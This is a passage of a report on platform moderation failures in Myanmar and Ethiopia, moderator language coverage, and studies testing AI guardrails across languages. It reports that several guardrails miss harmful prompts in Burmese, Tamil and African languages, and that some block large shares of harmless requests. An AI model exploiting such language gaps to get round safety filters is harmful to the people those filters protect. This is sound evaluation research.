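Meanwhile Facebook's ranking software was spreading some of the same material. In 2014 activists had designed stickers with messages such as "Think before you share", which users could post under hateful content. They later found that the software treated each sticker as a sign of interest and showed the content to more people. In April 2016 Facebook also launched Instant Articles in Myanmar, a programme that let publishers earn money from their traffic on Facebook. Hundreds of new sites appeared within months, many of which made money by frightening readers. The people running one page with about a million followers asked readers to like a post if they agreed that the army should "kill them all".

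### What the investigators did and concluded

The UN Human Rights Council sent a fact-finding mission to establish what Myanmar's security forces had done, and Facebook's role was a secondary question. According to Human Rights Watch, the mission conducted 875 in-depth interviews and used only information it could corroborate. Its August 2018 report, which Euronews (2018) quotes, calls Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and the company's response "slow and ineffective".

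The mission had experienced Facebook's response firsthand when it repeatedly reported a post that called a human rights defender a traitor. Users shared the post over 1,000 times, and commenters called for his death. But the mission did not determine how far Facebook posts had led to violence, and it asked for an independent investigation of that question.

A second UN body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, collects evidence for courts and has since looked at who was behind the hatred. Its *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) analyses the military's role through 43 Facebook pages from July to December 2017. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) puts the number of posts at 10,000 and says the UN body found coordinated campaigns, part of a wider strategy to dehumanise the Rohingya. Moderators therefore faced an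 organised opponent with a state's resources, as well as angry individuals.

Reuters investigated why moderation had failed. With the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, it collected more than 1,000 posts, comments, images and videos attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims that were still online in August 2018. Some were six years old. One comment, posted 11 days after Mark Zuckerberg promised the Senate dozens more Burmese-speaking moderators, proposed setting fire to a boatload of refugees. The collection shows that a lot of obvious hate speech stayed online, but not what proportion, because nobody outside Facebook knew how much there had been or how much the company had removed. The investigation is also the best source on the vendor, though its interviewees were former workers and Accenture disputed the description of the project as secretive.

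BSR, a non-profit consultancy, looked mainly at what Facebook should do next. Facebook paid for the study, but BSR kept editorial control. Between May and September 2018, BSR's staff visited Myanmar twice, consulted about 60 people and interviewed Facebook employees. BSR says the study was not an audit and did not set out to judge how well Facebook's processes worked. It found that people had used Facebook to incite violence and that the site had greatly widened freedom of expression in Myanmar. It described the relationship between posts and offline harm as "not fully understood".

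BSR's assessment did not include labour rights among its priorities, so it is of little use for judging the vendor's role. It repeats Facebook's statement that the company "employed" 60 Myanmar language experts, although Reuters had found about that many working on Accenture's project. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, objected that the assessment sidestepped the difficult questions the UN mission had raised.

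Amnesty made the strongest claim, that Meta "substantially contributed" to the abuses and owes the Rohingya compensation. Its researchers interviewed 22 people, among them former Meta staff and ten Rohingya activists and refugees, and read leaked internal documents. They call the shortage of moderators "a significant factor" but blame Meta's ranking and recommendation systems more. In their view, moderators cannot keep up with software that keeps promoting what they are trying to remove. The leaked documents quoted in Amnesty's summary describe these systems in general, so applying them to Myanmar in 2017 is an inference. The sticker episode supports that inference, but nobody has measured how much of the anti-Rohingya material reached people through recommendations.

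*Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2024), a journal article, argues that most analyses of Facebook's role look only at posts that portray the Rohingya negatively, and that this focus makes the problem look much narrower than it was. The article still holds that such posts warrant action, whatever their causal effect. That is a sensible way to judge moderation, since a platform can fail to enforce its own rules whether or not anyone can trace a killing to a post.

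### What Facebook changed, and later tests

By November 2018, Facebook had hired 99 native speakers to review posts from Myanmar, according to its response to BSR, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018). The company had banned 20 individuals and organisations, including the army's commander-in-chief, and had begun removing false information that could contribute to imminent violence. It had also stopped offering Zawgyi as an interface language to new users.

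Facebook decided against opening an office in Myanmar. Warofka told Cheney (2018), in *Why Facebook needs more than technical fixes in Myanmar and beyond*, that local staff could be in danger and could give the government more leverage over what stayed online. BSR was also unsure whether Facebook could have banned the generals if its staff had been within their reach. These risks are a problem for Barrett's proposal to base moderators in or near the countries whose posts they review, and a reason to choose a nearby country when the government itself is the offender.

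Facebook's main evidence of improvement was its rate of proactive detection, the share of removed hate speech that it found before users reported it. The rate in Myanmar rose from 13% in the last quarter of 2017 to 52% in the second quarter of 2018 and 63% in the third, when Facebook acted on about 64,000 items and had found about 40,000 of them itself. The increase was large, but the rate only covers posts that Facebook acted on. It would have been 63% whether Facebook had missed 10,000 other hateful posts or a million.

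In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook's systems by submitting eight adverts in Burmese, taken from hate speech that the UN mission had recorded. Facebook accepted all eight. Global Witness's *Appeal to the Oversight Board* says that the group chose plain statements with no coded language. It deleted the adverts before anyone could see them. The group told Silicon Republic, in *Facebook fails to detect hate speech against Rohingya, report claims*, that it used adverts to avoid posting hate speech itself, and was not suggesting that hatred spreads mainly through paid content. Facebook did not reply to Global Witness, but *Kill more* (Milko and Ortutay, 2022) reports that the company said it had added Burmese speakers and language technology.

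Eight adverts are too few to measure a failure rate. If Facebook caught a quarter of such adverts and each result were independent, all eight would still get through about one time in ten. The result still rules out anything close to reliable advert detection. It is weaker evidence about ordinary posts, which may go through different checks.

Human Rights Myanmar ran a larger test on ordinary posts. From August 2025 to July 2026, its researchers found 232 public Facebook posts they judged serious enough to justify restriction under international human rights law. They watched each post for a month, reported those still online, and appealed when Facebook rejected a report.

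| Stage | Posts removed | Posts still online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After one month, before any report by the researchers | 132 | 100 |
| After their reports | 3 | 97 |
| After their appeals | 13 | 84 |

Over half the posts were gone within a month, which is far better than anything described in 2017, though some users may have deleted their own posts. The reporting system did much worse. Facebook rejected 89 of the 100 reports and never answered eight. Most of the rejections came after exactly 96 or 120 hours, and most rejections of appeals came after exactly 156. Human Rights Myanmar suspects that software was closing overdue reports without anyone assessing them, but says that batch processing could produce the same pattern. If the suspicion is right, Facebook was again closing reports unread, as the activists say it did a decade earlier.

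The researchers found posts through keyword searches, Facebook's recommendations and tips from other groups, so the sample was not random. They also left out the most dangerous posts, which they reported at once. During the same period, Meta was deliberately removing less. Its worldwide removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025, after Zuckerberg announced a policy of "more speech and fewer mistakes". Human Rights Myanmar does not claim that this policy caused its results, and it could not tell whether software, employees or a vendor's moderators had made any given decision.

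### Ethiopia's Tigray war

Facebook also received a warning about Ethiopia. Nearly a year before war broke out in the northern region of Tigray in November 2020, David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, urged social media companies to set up channels for local groups to report dangerous posts quickly. *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026), an opinion article that sides with Meta's critics, describes what followed.

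Sama's Facebook moderators worked at a review centre in Nairobi. In December 2022 Meta named Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya as languages in which it was improving its ability to catch harmful posts in Ethiopia, where people speak more than 80 languages. Meta was referring to software as well as people, so the list does not show which languages Sama's moderators could read or how many moderators worked in each.

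Meta also had "trusted partners", local organisations that could report posts to it directly. As in Myanmar, the partners supplied local knowledge and the company made the decisions. Ethiopian partners complained that Meta was complacent about the posts they reported. One said Facebook staff had replied that they were not "arbiters of truth". Gathimba also cites an internal document as evidence that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing posts, to protect its measure of user engagement. If these accounts are accurate, the partners' reports failed at a stage decided by Meta's own employees and policies.

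A Facebook post alleged that Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan professor of chemistry at Bahir Dar University, had links to the Tigray People's Liberation Front, the party fighting the government. The post went viral. Some commenters called him a snake, and others urged readers to act quickly, complaining that the posts were only warning him. On 3 November 2021, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead. His son is among those now suing Meta in Kenya.

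The link between the posts and violence is closer here than in most of the evidence from Myanmar, because the posts named one man, readers called for action against him, and he was killed within weeks. This does not prove that the killers read the posts or that they would have spared him without them. It also does not show who failed. A moderator in Nairobi might have approved the posts, software might have ranked them too low for review, or a Meta employee might have judged that they broke no rule. Each would call for a different remedy, and only the first would suggest a failure by the vendor.

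Software was not a reliable backstop in Amharic. Global Witness submitted hateful adverts in that language, including calls to kill or starve people, and Facebook accepted them. A spokesperson admitted that it should not have. A week later the group submitted two more, and Facebook accepted both within hours.

### How much did outsourcing add?

The work that Facebook kept in-house in Myanmar went no better than the work it outsourced, which suggests that outsourcing was not the main problem. Facebook's own operation in Dublin had three Burmese speakers in April 2018, far fewer than the vendor had. Facebook employees handled the activists' urgent warnings slowly and one copy at a time. Its policy staff wrote the rule that protected the posts about bamboo sticks, and its engineers built the ranking software and the faulty reporting tool.

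Money was not a serious obstacle either. Moderators in Kuala Lumpur earned about $850 to $1,000 a month, so a hundred would have cost at most $1.2 million a year in wages. Even if Accenture had charged ten times that, the cost would have been less than a thousandth of Facebook's 2017 profit of $15.9 billion. A former employee told Amnesty International that Facebook was reluctant to hire specific staff for every country and so staffed only the "important" ones.

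The pace of hiring also suggests that the number of Burmese-speaking moderators was limited by how many Facebook asked for. A Facebook official told Reuters that the company used vendors because they specialise in expanding such operations quickly. Yet the number of Burmese-speaking moderators grew by only about two a month between late 2015 and June 2018, then by about seven a month until November, after the Senate hearing and the UN report. It is hard to see why recruitment would have become so much easier just as Facebook came under pressure, though Accenture may have found Burmese speakers hard to recruit at first, which would explain why it wanted to leave Manila.

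Hart and colleagues' theory concerns contractors who cut quality without the client's agreement. It does not fit this case well, because Facebook knew that its language coverage was poor and was slow to pay for better. Moderators in Manila told Facebook that they could not read the posts, and activists told it the same thing for years.

Outsourcing made some things worse. Facebook first sent Myanmar's posts to a moderation site that suited a large vendor operation but had no Burmese speakers. Later, the activists begged for contacts who understood the language and could decide cases without a translator. Dozens of people in Kuala Lumpur at least spoke the language, but they worked on one-year contracts and had agreed not to reveal that Facebook was the client. An in-house team could have spoken to the activists directly, if Facebook had allowed it. Facebook could also have arranged such contact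 through Accenture, so even this problem came partly from the terms Facebook chose.

On this evidence, underinvestment did more harm than outsourcing. The harm added by amplification is harder to determine because the companies hold the data needed to measure it. No investigation can establish how many fewer people would have died if Facebook had hired a hundred Burmese speakers in 2014. Myanmar's army had its own newspapers and television, and soldiers carried out most of the killing on orders. Better moderation might have weakened public support for the soldiers without stopping the killing.

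Investigators also chose Myanmar and Ethiopia because of the violence there. To isolate the effect of outsourcing, they would need to compare similar countries, some moderated by vendors and some in-house, including countries where no violence followed. Meta could at least reduce the uncertainty about Myanmar by publishing its 2017 staffing figures and its records of what happened to each reported post. It has preserved data from the accounts and pages it banned in 2018, and in 2020 it began giving some of that data to the UN's investigators.

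## What company figures and leaked documents show about language coverage

Leaked documents and official staffing figures give a wider view of how often Facebook lacked moderators who could read a country's languages, which the cases of Myanmar and Ethiopia can't show. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed a large set of internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. News organisations obtained redacted copies, now known as the Facebook Papers. The employees who wrote them were mostly trying to reduce harm on the site, so the documents probably show its failures better than its successes.

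### How Facebook ranked countries

Platformer's *The tier list* describes how Facebook sorted the world's countries into tiers at the end of 2019 to decide how much extra protection each would get around elections. Brazil, India and the United States were in tier zero, with "war rooms" that monitored the site continuously. Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel and Italy were in tier one and got most of the same help. Another 22 countries were in tier two and had no war rooms. In the rest of the world, Facebook would examine election material only if a moderator escalated it, and the moderator would presumably have needed to understand the language it was written in.

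Facebook also ranked countries by their risk of violence. Sissons and Isaac (2021) write in *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk* that the company repeated the ranking every six months, based on conditions in each country, current events and how much people there relied on its apps. Sissons, Facebook's director of human rights policy, told Platformer that the process followed UN principles, under which companies weigh how severe and widespread a possible harm is.

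Spending more on some countries than others is reasonable in principle, since a country close to civil war needs more help than a calm one. But Facebook lacked basic tools in some of the countries it ranked as most at risk. In 2020 it had no classifier, or automatic filter, for misinformation in Myanmar, Pakistan or Ethiopia, and none for hate speech in Ethiopia. By December, a project to place language experts in countries had reached six of ten tier-one countries and none in tier two.

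Even countries in the top tier could have poor language coverage. According to an internal study of Hindu nationalist groups in India, "much of this content is never flagged or actioned" because Facebook lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers. In a Reuters article republished by TechCentral, Facebook replied that it had added hate speech classifiers for Hindi in 2018 and Bengali in 2020. It added classifiers for violence and incitement in those languages only in 2021, so the study may have been referring to those, or the earlier ones may have worked poorly.

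Facebook employees and contractors spent more than 3.2 million hours in 2020 finding, labelling or removing false or misleading information, according to Business Insider's *Facebook spent the equivalent of 319 years* (2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. About 2.8 million of those hours, or 87%, went on posts from the United States. The rest amounted to the work of roughly 200 full-time workers for all other countries combined. Over 90% of Facebook's users were outside the United States and Canada, so the company spent well over 50 times as much time per user on American posts as on posts from elsewhere.

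The 87% figure covers only false information, not all moderation, and comes from a year with a pandemic and a US presidential election. The American share for hate speech may have been different. The figure is still hard to reconcile with Facebook's statement to Reuters that it tackled abuse abroad with the same intensity as at home.

Money also affected which reports anyone read. In a May 2019 note that Platformer quotes, Facebook said it would make hate speech harder to report and would automatically close some reports if few people had seen the post or the problem was not severe. One reason was that reviewers found no violation in 75% of hate speech reports. Another was that the company was over its budget for outside moderators and planned to reduce their number, partly by not replacing those who left. Activists in Myanmar had complained for years that Facebook closed reports unread,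 which the company now planned to do deliberately. The rule about views probably also put small languages at a disadvantage, because fewer people can read posts in them and their audiences are usually smaller.

### What it meant to cover a language

Facebook used several different counts of its languages in October 2021, and each measured something different.

| What the figure counts | Languages |
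| --- | --- |
| Languages in which users posted | More than 160 |
| Languages with translated menus and prompts | More than 110 |
| Languages with native speakers reviewing posts | More than 70 |
| Languages with a published translation of the rules | About half of the 110 |
| Languages in which software looked for hate speech | More than 50 |

Facebook offered its service in about 40 more languages than its moderators could review. It declined to tell Reuters whether it required a minimum number of moderators for each language, so a language may have counted as covered with only one. Facebook planned to publish its rules in 59 languages by the end of 2021 and in another 20 by the end of 2022, which would still have left about 30 without them. Only about 15,000 of the 40,000 people Facebook said worked on "safety and security" were moderators.

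The missing translations included Dari and Pashto, Afghanistan's two main languages. Facebook also had no list of Afghan slurs to build a filter from, according to the Associated Press article *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (MPR News, 2021).

These gaps were slow to close. An internal note said that once a country became a priority, building hate speech classifiers and improving enforcement typically took a year. For short outbreaks of violence, it recommended faster emergency tools. Sissons and Isaac describe one such tool, which shows suspect posts to fewer people until a moderator has checked them. A post that software rates as 50% likely to break the rules may be shown to fewer people than one rated 25% likely. This requires software that can rate posts in the language they are written in. By October 2021 Facebook was running hate speech detection in Amharic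 and Oromo. Its published list of detection languages did not include Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray, where war had been going on for almost a year, though it had hired people who could review posts in Tigrinya.

A company can also list a language as covered but lack moderators who know many of its dialects. Arabic was Facebook's third most common language, and it has about 30 dialects. Most of the moderators for the Middle East were Moroccan. One document said reviewers from Yemen, Libya and the Gulf states were "either missing" or had "very low representation". Some moderators used Google Translate. The documents recommended hiring people from the missing countries and assigning moderators only posts in dialects they knew. Facebook told the Associated Press that it had "more work to do" on Arabic.

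The best-known statistic about Arabic moderation is that 77% of some set of decisions about terrorist content were wrong, but reports disagree about whether moderators or software made them. MPR News reports that moderators flagged inoffensive posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, by Lien and Vishwanath, attributes the errors to algorithms. The figure is probably a share of the posts that Facebook had flagged or removed, since Facebook could hardly have flagged 77% of all harmless Arabic posts. The disagreement matters for outsourcing because better-qualified moderators at a vendor would not fix errors made by Facebook's software.

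Another way to cover a language is to translate its posts and show them to moderators who read English. Lien and Vishwanath found a leaked document in which Facebook had done this with Google Translate. The tool had translated one Mandarin comment meaning "You go die" as "Monkey". The researchers showed four of the document's Mandarin phrases to people in Taiwan and Facebook's translations to people in the United States, and asked whether each broke rules against hate speech and similar material. After removing people who objected to two or more harmless phrases, they had 88 answers in Mandarin and 175 in English. Overall, the two groups' judgements differed significantly.

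Some of that difference could come from culture, since Americans and Taiwanese people may disagree about an insult even when the translation is perfect. Four phrases from a document about borderline posts also can't show how often translation fails. But the "Monkey" example doesn't depend on survey results, because even a careful English-speaking moderator would have had no way to see the threat.

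### Moderators and users in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report on their moderators and the languages they know, so Meta now publishes the number of reviewers for every official EU language. For the first half of 2025, Meta listed 635 for German and three for Latvian.

Germany and Austria together had 37.1 million monthly Facebook users, or about 58,000 for each German-language reviewer. Latvia had 1.1 million, or about 367,000 for each Latvian-language reviewer, six times as many. The table adds four other languages.

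| Language | Reviewers | Facebook users (millions) | Users per reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Croatian | 56 | 2.3 | 41,000 |
| German | 635 | 37.1 | 58,000 |
| Italian | 343 | 36.5 | 106,000 |
| Polish | 135 | 24.5 | 181,000 |
| Lithuanian | 11 | 2.2 | 200,000 |
| Latvian | 3 | 1.1 | 367,000 |

These ratios are rough because the reviewers also work on Instagram, while the user counts cover only Facebook, and because not everyone in a country posts in its official language. Many people in Latvia use Russian, which is not an official EU language, and other reviewers handle those posts. Even if a third of Latvia's users posted only in Russian, there would be about 244,000 remaining users for each Latvian-language reviewer, four times the German figure.

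A language's size doesn't fully explain its staffing. Croatian has more moderators per user than German, perhaps because Croatian speakers can also read posts from Serbia and Bosnia, which would make a larger team more useful. Polish has fewer per user than either, despite its 24.5 million users.

For the smallest languages, the number of reviewers is more informative than the ratio. Meta says its team works around the clock, but three Latvian reviewers working 40 hours each can cover only 120 of the 168 hours in a week. Meta therefore can't always have one on duty unless it borrows people from elsewhere. Maltese had one reviewer and Irish had none. Almost all Irish speakers can report a post in English, but a moderator who reads only English can't judge a post written in Irish.

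Spanish and Portuguese had 5,199 of the 7,932 reviewers in Meta's table. By the same method, Portugal had one reviewer for every 3,600 Facebook users, which is implausibly generous. Meta says its Spanish and Portuguese teams provide global coverage, so many of these reviewers probably spend much of their time on posts from Latin America. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* avoids this problem by comparing moderators with the estimated amount of content in each language, and finds that Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic have far fewer moderators for their content than English. The study covers six companies and also finds that smaller platforms leave millions of EU users with no moderator for their national language. A Danish government review of the eight largest platforms, Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Ugennemsigtige rapporter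 peger på huller i techgiganters indholdsmoderation* (2026), likewise concludes that the platforms give the EU's languages unequal priority.

Meta and TikTok have since cut their moderator numbers. Meta's EU total fell from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900 in its report for the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today, a trade publication. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the same half-year, 41% fewer than in October 2024, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). Meta is replacing some human review with AI, so a smaller workforce doesn't necessarily mean worse moderation. But the totals don't show which languages lost people. Losing one reviewer could have little effect on German moderation but would cut the Latvian team by a third.

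The law also leaves out much of the information needed for a comparison with Myanmar or Ethiopia. Meta gives no staffing figures for Burmese, Amharic or any other language that is not official in the EU. It says it works with outside companies, but not how many of the 635 German reviewers they employ, so readers can't tell from the table whether vendors or Meta's own employees cover small languages better. It also doesn't say where the reviewers live or which dialects they know.

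### What AI companies disclose

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest study so far of what AI developers publish about the social effects of their models. It covers 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, such as academic papers and public rankings. Of the later sources, 211 came only from outsiders, 17 came only from developers, and 20 contained results from both. The researchers scored each report on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and "data and content moderation labor", and also interviewed developers.

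The labour category covers the pay, wellbeing and other working conditions of people who prepare training data and moderate content. This work is close to the AI safety labour that vendors sell, though it also includes data work unrelated to safety. The category doesn't specifically cover the vendor's name or the languages its workers read, so a developer could describe fair pay in detail without revealing whether anyone had labelled harmful text in Tigrinya.

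Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, while outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more widely and rigorously. Outsiders with access to a model can test it for these problems, but only the developer can say with authority who labelled its data and on what terms.

In the interviews, developers said that such disclosures were a low priority unless they helped to sell the product or the law required them. Facebook's history fits this. The company would not tell Reuters in 2018 how many Burmese speakers it had, but it now reports its single Maltese reviewer because EU law requires it. Reuel and colleagues want laws that make AI developers more transparent too. Some of these researchers had worked on models or evaluations in the study, although they scored those by the same procedure as the rest.

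The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators that cover the whole supply chain behind a model. According to Reuel and colleagues, the 2024 edition covered 14 models and treated risk evaluations only in broad terms. An index like this rewards developers for publishing information, so a developer could gain points for admitting that it had tested a filter in only two languages, even if it did nothing to improve the filter.

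### From staffing to results

Staffing figures are most useful when they are at or near zero. A platform can't reliably enforce its rules in a language if it has no moderator for that language and no software that works in it. Above that minimum, headcount is a much weaker guide to quality, since ten moderators who know a region's slang may do better than fifty who don't.

Meta's report includes one measure closer to results, the share of automatic removals that the company later reversed. Better-staffed languages did not have consistently lower rates. Meta reversed 18.5% of automatic removals in German, 10.2% in Latvian, 6.8% in Croatian and 24.7% in Maltese, which had a single reviewer. A low rate could mean that the software makes few mistakes in that language, or that few users appeal and nobody notices the mistakes. Meta warns that some of the removals it reverses were not errors, and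 that it never reverses some errors.

The headline figure of 4.1% combines Facebook with Instagram. The rates for ordinary Facebook posts are higher, ranging from 5.9% to 24.7% across the 24 official languages. None of these rates includes harmful posts that the software missed, which were the main complaint in Myanmar.

To measure results, Meta could take a random sample of posts in each language, including removed ones, and have native speakers judge them without knowing what the company had decided. This would give it two error rates for Latvian, one for harmful posts left up and one for harmless posts taken down, to compare with the German ones. Outsiders can't draw that sample because they can't see what Meta has removed. They can learn much more about a chatbot by sending it the same request in German and Latvian and comparing the answers. If the Latvian answer is worse, they still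 need the developer to tell them whether anyone who reads Latvian labelled the data or tested the filter.

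## Tests of AI guardrails across languages

Between December 2025 and October 2026, four studies tested how well guardrails work in languages other than English. They cover Burmese and Amharic, two languages in which Facebook's moderation failed badly. Two of the studies are by companies writing about their own guardrails.

### How a test works

Researchers test a guardrail on prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The guardrail scores each prompt and blocks those above its threshold. The false negative rate is the percentage of harmful prompts it misses, and the false positive rate is the percentage of harmless prompts it blocks. Researchers can test it on a chatbot's responses in the same way.

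Both rates change with the threshold, so they describe a guardrail at only one setting. Researchers therefore also use summary scores. Precision is the percentage of blocked prompts that are harmful, and recall is the percentage of harmful prompts that the guardrail blocks. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is low if either precision or recall is low.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures a guardrail's performance across all thresholds. Researchers plot precision against recall at every threshold and measure the area under the curve. A perfect guardrail gets 100. A guardrail that scores prompts at random gets roughly the percentage of harmful prompts in the test, so an AUPRC of 60 is poor if 58% of the prompts are harmful and very good if 4% are.

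### Who wrote the prompts

Many non-English tests are machine translations of English ones. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) wanted prompts that native speakers had written or checked. Their test, *SEA-SafeguardBench*, has 13,830 prompts and 7,810 chatbot responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages: Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. They hired 50 university students who spoke these languages and paid them $18 an hour.

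For a general set, the researchers took 600 prompts from existing English tests, translated them by machine and had the students rewrite the translations to sound natural. For a set on local topics, the students chose 1,338 subjects, such as festivals, laws and public figures, and wrote harmless and harmful prompts about them. The prompts in a set on taboos request texts that encourage or explain things people should not do in a given country. Four annotators labelled each taboo prompt, and prompts without a clear majority went into a "sensitive" category.

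*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) has about 2,000 prompts in each of ten African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. An AI model, Grok 3, generated scenarios for particular countries, such as fake fundraising for refugees in Goma, and wrote two harmless and two harmful prompts for each scenario. Native speakers then corrected machine translations of the prompts and labelled them harmful or harmless. Using an AI model to write the prompts spared the annotators some exposure to disturbing material, but the test mostly contains harms that Grok could generate. All three annotators agreed on about 99% of the labels, in some cases after a second look, so the prompts are probably more clear-cut than much of what real users send.

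### How far accuracy falls outside English

Tasawong and colleagues tested four commercial services and 20 guardrails, 11 of them built for the purpose and nine of them general chat models told to act as classifiers. On prompts, average AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) was lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English by 5.7 points on the general set, 6.1 on local topics and 5.4 on taboos. On responses, it was lower by 5.7 points on the general set and 5.8 on taboos. Results were weakest in Tamil and Burmese.

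The average fall is five or six points, but some falls are much larger. The table gives AUPRC on the prompts in the general set. The last row averages the 22 systems for which the study lists every language separately.

| Guardrail | English | Thai | Tamil | Burmese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 93.9 | 91.6 | 90.6 | 85.7 |
| Lakera Guard | 82.4 | 76.4 | 74.6 | 74.5 |
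| PolyGuard-Qwen 0.5B | 91.3 | 85.7 | 66.9 | 56.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.0 | 83.1 | 71.3 | 58.3 |
| Average of 22 systems | 87.3 | 84.1 | 79.7 | 75.7 |

Since 58% of these prompts are harmful, a system that scored them at random would get about 58. The average system beat that by 29 points in English but by less than 18 in Burmese. OpenAI's service was no better than chance in Burmese, and at its standard threshold it flagged none of the 600 prompts.

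A guardrail can have a respectable AUPRC and still block few harmful prompts. ShieldGemma 2B, a small guardrail from Google, had an AUPRC of 74.0 in Burmese, but its F1 score and false positive rate imply that it caught only about 15 of the 349 harmful prompts. It scored harmful prompts above harmless ones fairly often, but almost all the harmful prompts fell below the threshold for blocking. Tasawong and colleagues found that two other guardrails had their best F1 scores at a threshold of about 0.1, far below the usual 0.5. Some harmful prompts are therefore missed because of the threshold setting, which an operator can change in minutes if it has labelled prompts to check the result against.

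AUPRC on prompts was about 36 points lower for taboos than for the general set, in both English and the regional languages. Much of that gap comes from the measure, which tends to be lower when fewer prompts are harmful. Only 22% of the taboo prompts counted as harmful, because the researchers classed "sensitive" prompts as harmless. The responses give a fairer comparison because the two sets had similar shares of harmful responses, and AUPRC on responses was 21 points lower for taboos. A guardrail can work well in English and still fail to detect that an English sentence about Buddhist monks would offend people in Myanmar.

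Some misses on the taboo set are not faults, though. One request that the annotators labelled harmful was for a blog post saying that it is acceptable to criticise Buddhism. A company that values free expression might want its guardrail to allow that request.

In the African test, nearly half of the purpose-built guardrails scored 53.1% or less at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, where tossing a coin would score about 50%. These are weighted F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for the two kinds of prompt. General chat models from the large AI companies did far better, and the best open model, which its developers had trained further on African languages, reached 90.6%. The comparison is a little unfair to the guardrails, because several of them date from 2023 to 2025 and many of the chat models came out in 2026. It still shows that many of the guardrails a business can download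 fail at a task that other AI models can do in these languages.

### Missed harm and blocked requests

A summary score doesn't show which kind of mistake a guardrail makes. In the African languages, Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harm, while the other purpose-built guardrails tended to block harmless prompts.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, gives both error rates for each group of languages. The company trained two versions of its guardrail, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, on about 1.2 million prompts in 46 languages.

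| Language group | Harmless blocked (0.8B) | Harmful missed (0.8B) | Harmless blocked (4B) | Harmful missed (4B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic-script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |
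| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |

On the test in the table, the small model misses harm least often in English, and its rate for the Southeast Asian group is 29 times as high. The report's text instead compares the other languages with English rates of 4.3% for false positives and 9.5% for missed harm, which come from separate, English-only tests. That comparison makes the model appear to miss more harm in English than in any other group. It also exaggerates the gap in false positives. On the same test, the model blocks harmless prompts about as often in English as in Chinese or Arabic, and only the Southeast Asian and Indic groups are far worse.

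Those two groups may also cover fewer languages than their names suggest. The table's overall averages match a public test called PolyGuardPrompts if each of its 17 languages counts equally. Thai is the only Southeast Asian language in that test and Hindi the only Indic one, so the two worst rows probably describe Thai and Hindi alone. On the *SEA-SafeguardBench* test, guardrails generally did better in Thai than in Burmese, so HaloGuard's results in Burmese could be even worse.

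The larger model blocks fewer harmless prompts but misses more harm in both weak groups. So part of the difference between the two sizes could come from the larger model having a higher threshold for blocking, rather than a better understanding of the languages.

Suppose people send 10,000 prompts in English and 10,000 in a Southeast Asian language, and 100 in each batch are harmful. The small model's rates would give the following results.

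| | English | Southeast Asian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful prompts missed, out of 100 | 0.3 | 8.7 |
| Harmless prompts blocked, out of 9,900 | 2,188 | 6,207 |
| Prompts blocked for each harmful one caught | 23 | 69 |

No company could sell a chatbot that refuses 63% of harmless requests, so it would raise the threshold, and more than nine harmful prompts would then get through. With one threshold for all languages, it would have to choose between blocking too much in Thai and missing too much in English. Separate thresholds would help, but someone has to label prompts in each language to set them. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a separate threshold for each kind of harm but doesn't mention separate thresholds for each language.

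The number of blocked requests also depends heavily on which harmless prompts are in the test. On the other English tests, the same model blocked 4.3% of harmless prompts. At that rate, it would have blocked requests from about 430 people here instead of 2,188. Users mostly ask about ordinary things, so real figures would probably be lower in both columns.

### Garbled answers that look like refusals

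A prompt that gets past the guardrail may still receive a safe answer, because developers also train chatbots to refuse. Tasawong and colleagues found that, on the general set, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered safely 98.9% of the time in English and 98.4% in the regional languages, while Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fell from 90.9% to 83.6%. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers, and it may have marked some harmful ones as safe because it is also less accurate in these languages.

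Judging answers is even harder when the chatbot writes the language badly. Azime and colleagues used another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to assess answers in the African languages. Many replies to harmful requests gave no help because they were incoherent, incomplete or in the wrong language, with no sign that the chatbot had recognised any danger. The researchers call this "incidental non-assistance". A test that measures only whether the chatbot helped would count such a reply as a safe refusal.

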